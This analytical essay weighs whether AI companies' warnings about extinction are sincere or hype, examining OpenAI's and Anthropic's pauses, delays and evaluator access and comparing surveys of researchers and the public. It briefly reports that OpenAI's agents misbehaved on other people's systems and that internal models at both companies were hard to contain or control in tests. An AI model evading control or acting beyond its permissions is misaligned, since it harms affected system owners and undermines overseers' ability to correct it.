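On 29 September, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Donald Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

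Those six companies include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had rejected a coordinated slowdown that same September. Since both sides of the argument are willing to accept audits, a company's willingness is almost no evidence that it believes the warnings. The audits may still be useful, depending on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone outside the companies reads the results.

### OpenAI's pauses and finances

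OpenAI's pauses did interrupt its work, and its monitoring also costs money. Liu reports that the monitoring system OpenAI introduced after the summer's incidents needs roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. If that figure held for a training project with $100 million of monitored computing, the monitoring would add about $20 million.

But both pauses came after OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on other people's systems. A company that did not fear human extinction would also stop to fix a fault that exposed it to lawsuits and angry officials. The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI took these accidents seriously than that Altman expects a catastrophe.

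Liu reports that online commenters also suspected "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. The commenters had no evidence that this had happened, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell a real safety pause from an excuse, because they could not see which runs OpenAI had stopped, what it had planned to do with them or what result had satisfied it that training was safe again.

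The delayed listing is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI's revenue rose 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. A company losing about $135 million a day needs a lot of capital, so postponing a share sale could hurt it. But it might also have been a poor time to ask investors for money, and safety is a more attractive explanation than weak results, so the delay does little to confirm Altman's reason, though it may be true.

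OpenAI also kept working towards releases. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical" for hacking and already described the safeguards needed for release. By October Epoch AI was testing Astra on office work. Caution probably delayed Astra and restricted its strongest abilities, but it did not keep the model off the market.

### Anthropic's two months

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), 58 days after Amodei called for a slower pace. He had not promised in his essay to stop releases, so he broke no commitment. Still, the public could see little difference between paced frontier development and the usual kind.

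Later that month, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

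The report suggests that employees, and not only executives with something to sell, hold these fears. It isn't evidence that the employees sacrificed anything over their fears, because they were still at work. It also does not establish how dangerous the models are, since outsiders could not examine the models.

Amodei published his second essay six days later, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Besides proposing legislation, he listed what the company had done voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

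This is the closest any company came to meeting Sacks's challenge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the new model would have raised Anthropic's sales by a tenth (an invented figure), reaching customers six weeks late would cost about $785 million in revenue. Anthropic would lose less if it made up the time later, and more if customers moved to a rival.

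However, outsiders have only Amodei's word for the original schedule. Large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips, and a company could describe such a delay as caution. Evaluators with employee-level access could check the company's account by comparing planning documents from before the delay with what happened.

The 14-day wait looks more like a gesture. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei considers this experimental, a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, researchers can presumably keep using the previous model. If the new one would make them 20 percent faster (another invented figure), they lose about three days of work at the old speed. They could lose much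 more if a new model made research several times faster, which is also when a pause would matter most.

Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced the same day, could become expensive, but the company gave up little at first because it had put its newest model on sale only three weeks earlier. The pause also does not address the danger that worries Amodei most. A company that does not release a powerful model loses sales, but it can still use the model to build the next one. If AI systems speed up their own development, that will happen inside the company.

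Anthropic's commitment to $895 billion of future spending suggests that it did not expect a long slowdown, since a company that did would have had good reason to commit to less or insist on easier terms. But some of the contracts may predate the call to slow down, and Anthropic needs computing power to serve customers and study safety as well as to train models.

### The evaluators

Letting evaluators in costs little money, but it could expose a company that is bluffing. If Anthropic were exaggerating what its models could do, evaluators with badges and company laptops would be well placed to find out. They could also discover problems it was hiding. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

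Whether this commitment is a credible sign of honesty depends on what the evaluators can publish. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for its redactions to METR's October assessment, but a dishonest company has much less to fear from an evaluator that needs its permission to reveal the important findings. The commitment would be far more convincing if evaluators had a clear right to report an incident or a broken promise, even over the company's objection.

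### Was it a corporate plot?

The best-known recent defence of the companies' sincerity is Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, so he has a public stake in the danger being real. He calls three explanations for the warnings "clearly false": that the companies want to make their product look powerful, to distract from present harms, or to have governments shut out smaller competitors.

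Part of his case is that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, a claim that depends on surveys as well as on prominent individuals. He also points to people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Neither could have been trying to raise the share price for his own benefit. These are costly signals in the full sense, but they come from people who decided that working at the companies was wrong, so they are weaker evidence about the executives who stayed.

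Alexander's argument from history applies directly to the executives. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate.

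That year Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. According to the *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's 2026 plan follows the same idea as Hedley's proposal, with agreements first among companies and then among countries.

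This history is strong evidence against one version of the hype account, in which Amodei made up his fear to sell Claude, because he would have had to start years before there was anything to sell. If he is sincere, the history doesn't help us tell whether he publicises his fear in spite of the commercial effect or publicises it more because it also helps the company. The 2013 debate is equally likely in either case.

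Alexander also argues that such plots, if they existed, would be incredibly dumb. In June, the government took the danger seriously enough to force Anthropic's two leading models offline, which gives this argument some support. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and a tactic that backfires with one audience may work with another.

### Sincere leaders and the race

Many critics' arguments do not depend on the companies acting in bad faith. Gary Marcus already accepts that many of the people giving the warnings are sincere. Paris Marx could likewise grant Amodei's sincerity and still object to the power he gains. If a frightened public asks the people who built the technology how to control it, those people acquire influence whether or not they wanted it. Dave Karpf's complaint that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow also holds regardless of motive, because a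 rule that kept competitors in their current order would benefit a sincere leader as much as a cynical one.

Alexander's evidence does not rebut this objection, because it concerns what Amodei believes rather than what he gains. The objection is about who should decide, and it gives no reason to doubt the danger. Coxon, who thinks the danger is real, made a version of this argument when he resigned.

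The other common reply is that people who feared extinction would stop building the technology. Umoh notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the leaders acknowledge a possible catastrophe while they race to make the technology more powerful. Huo (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that researchers told NPR much the same about the companies' priorities. Amodei feared an arms race in 2017, and his company has since helped to lead it.

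Someone who believes the warnings about AI can have a consistent reason to keep building it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 20 percent if Anthropic stays in the race and 22 percent if it leaves and a less careful company takes its place. Someone who accepts both figures should stay, even though either risk is appalling. But if Anthropic's presence pushes its rivals to move faster, and this raises the first figure to 24 percent, the same person should leave. Staying in the race therefore contradicts the warnings only if it makes disaster more likely than leaving would.

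Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to improve other companies' habits but "also accelerates the field", and he thinks its record justifies the strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices, and that the harm outweighs the benefit because even the best practices are "woefully inadequate". He also finds that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, which fairly describes its behaviour between September and December.

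Neither of them can prove the point, because nobody can observe the race that would have happened without Anthropic. Amodei's answer allows the company to keep selling its models, and even an honest person can be slow to question such a profitable conclusion. In the second essay, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could test that promise only if the company named in advance the results that would lead it to stop, and let the evaluators announce them.

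## What do experts outside the companies believe?

According to the hype account, warnings of extinction are mainly a way to sell AI. If so, concern should be common inside AI companies and rare among people with no AI to sell. This prediction is loose, since academics read the same news as everyone else and some want company grants or jobs. Still, the hype account would gain support if independent researchers considered the danger negligible and should lose support if they don't.

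### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. It did the latest round in 2024 and published the results in 2026. The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. According to Alexander, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He also reports that 72 percent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

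The 2023 round used nearly the same questions, and its methods are easier to examine. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers that October for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to everyone it could contact who had published in six leading venues, about 20,000 people, and 15 percent responded. It paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would not be especially likely to reply.

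AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The most general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer from 1,321 people was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. A version limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5 percent.

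In 2016, an AI Impacts survey had already found that the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Chatbot marketing cannot explain those answers, because OpenAI was then a new research group with nothing to sell and Anthropic did not exist.

### What worries researchers most

Another large survey seems to point the other way. *Nature* reported in April 2026 that only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at University College London (UCL). The team emailed 99,516 published AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4.3 percent of those invited. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 percent because it counts everyone who started the survey.

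The UCL team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. It then sorted 3,718 answers by hand, assigning some to as many as three categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Hype got 5.1 percent and existential risk 3.4.

The figure for existential risk is low partly because the team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately, although both are close to what the existential account describes. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4 percent. But the team also split worries about how people use AI into several categories, and nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, far more researchers named one of these uses than one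 of the three risks.

### Why both results can be true

AI Impacts asked how likely an outcome is, while the UCL team asked what is on people's minds. A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something else. If that chance were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 1 percent per decade, while fraud and misinformation are already happening. A researcher might also put extinction aside because they can do nothing about it, or write "malicious use" while thinking of an engineered pandemic.

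Some of the UCL respondents reject the existential account. One wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and said the real worry was people using much less intelligent systems for their own benefit. But O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the 3 percent figure that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed.

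O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87 percent of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while only 9 percent think the risks are greater. This is harder to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey, in which over half of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The two surveys reached different people, and some respondents may expect benefits large enough to justify the risk. Many researchers may also give a probability when asked without letting it affect their general opinion of AI.

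### Which risks experts rank highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 risks on one scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries went through three rounds of questions.

The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, both under current practice and if companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe, plus misalignment for comparison.

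| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | Chance with cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Under current practice, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. That looks similar to the AI Impacts result, but Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe much more broadly. They included any outcome that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent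 by 2030.

When each expert chose three top concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power (23.5) and disinformation (22.1). This ranking fits the misuse account best. The existential account also gets some support, because 21.6 percent chose "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers harm from misaligned systems as well as from malicious people.

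The probabilities may be too high, because experts estimated them only for risks in their own field, and people tend to specialise in problems they consider serious. However, specialists do not always rate their own subject higher than other people do. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns, which everyone could choose from the full list, but only twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. The experts may also have imagined quite different "cost-effective efforts", since Saeri and colleagues deliberately described them in a single sentence.

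### Do company researchers worry more than academics?

Two of the surveys compare researchers in companies and universities directly, and neither finds the gap that the hype account predicts. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was at least 5 percent among both groups. In the UCL survey, the share naming existential risk was consistent between industry and academia, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

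The UCL team also found that researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and to name hype as their main worry (7 percent compared with 4 percent). These results suggest that any effort by companies to train their staff to spread fear has not worked well. But most of these researchers do not speak for their employers, and they may work for companies that have never warned anyone about extinction, so the comparison is weak evidence about chief executives.

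For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, including seven current and four former employees of frontier AI companies. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the other interviewees that it would lead to explosive growth.

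Company researchers may expect faster growth because they work with newer models, because people who already expect it are more likely to join, or because they own company shares. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Field and colleagues recruited many participants from papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through a training programme in AI safety, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field.

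### Who answers, and what they think the question means

People who choose to take part in a survey about AI risk can be very different from those who don't. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the 5 percent median among researchers. The questions differed slightly, but most of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

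The AI Impacts survey could have a milder version of this problem. If half of the 15 percent who responded gave extinction at least a 5 percent chance, that is about 7.5 percent of everyone invited, and the views of those who didn't respond are unknown. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median estimate as respondents overall, 5 percent. This is good evidence that the result isn't due to people with a special interest in the subject.

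Grace also criticises the UCL survey because its response rate was much lower, the paper reports no attempt to measure who did not respond, and the team excluded about 20 percent of completed surveys. She is defending her own work against a rival, but the UCL paper's figures support her on the response rate and the exclusions. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents selected themselves.

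They also criticise AI Impacts, which they describe as an organisation focused on existential risk. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern.

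The wording of the question has a large effect on the answers. One of AI Impacts' three versions asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median answer was 10 percent, twice that of the general version. But the narrower outcome can't be more probable than the general one, which includes loss of control along with every other way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered each version, but the groups were random and large, so the likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made disaster easier to imagine.

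The *FAQ* describes an even larger effect in a study by other researchers. When they gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the estimated risk of extinction was nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that respondents who write 5 percent mean something tiny, because they could have written 0 or 1. She also notes that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are reasonable replies, but the difference between a median of 5 percent and one of 10 matters little when the way a question is asked can change the answer this much.

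The outcome is also vaguely defined, since "disempowerment" could mean anything from enslavement to a comfortable life in which machines make the important decisions. Grace concedes that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. Headlines that present these results as a 5 or 10 percent chance that everyone dies are therefore wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* draws on a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters who answer questions every month. In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute then reported the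 answers as the probability of each scenario. The expected share of the panel can differ from the probability, since someone who is 60 percent sure of slow progress might expect 90 percent of the panel to agree on it by then.

Experts have a poor record of predicting AI progress. They thought some of the mathematical results AI achieved in 2026 were decades away. Many of them therefore estimated the risk of extinction while expecting to have much more time to make AI safe. Their mistake doesn't show whether those estimates are too high or too low.

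The surveys by AI Impacts and UCL also came before the hacking incidents and warnings of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Respondents could favour this because of concerns about lost jobs or concentrated power, so the result doesn't measure how many expect extinction.

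The surveys are too crude to establish how likely extinction is, but they are enough to reject the claim that only people with something to sell take the possibility seriously.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines experts' arguments instead of their numerical estimates. It uses several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The paper then compares optimists with pessimists to find the premises on which they could not both be right.

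The main divisions over existential risk were about forecasts and causes. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures for each new danger and breakthroughs that spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century, with no second chance after a mistake.

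Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cites measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measurements but questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good people are looking for, which more data would not settle.

Disagreements about forecasts and causes should in principle be easier to settle with evidence. The speed of progress is measurable, and the results of 2026 count against the slower forecasts. It is much harder to test safely whether people could recover from losing control of a superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little agreement.

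Koçak and colleagues studied guests whom one podcaster chose to invite, and people may argue differently in an interview than in a paper. The models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76 percent of the conclusions. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers. The researchers do not judge which arguments are sound or try to explain why people make them, so their analysis cannot test the hype account.

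### What the public believes

The public is more pessimistic than AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 British survey, in which 28 percent of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, about three times the share among researchers. But both groups chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

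In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 US adults polled by YouGov said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This is hard to compare with the researchers' median of 5 percent, because someone who puts the risk at 10 percent might well call that "somewhat likely". In the same poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many people both fear AI and find it useful.

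By the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 percent said the pace was too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

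About 8 in 10 people in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said this about competition with China, although fear of losing to China is Donald Trump's main objection to a slowdown.
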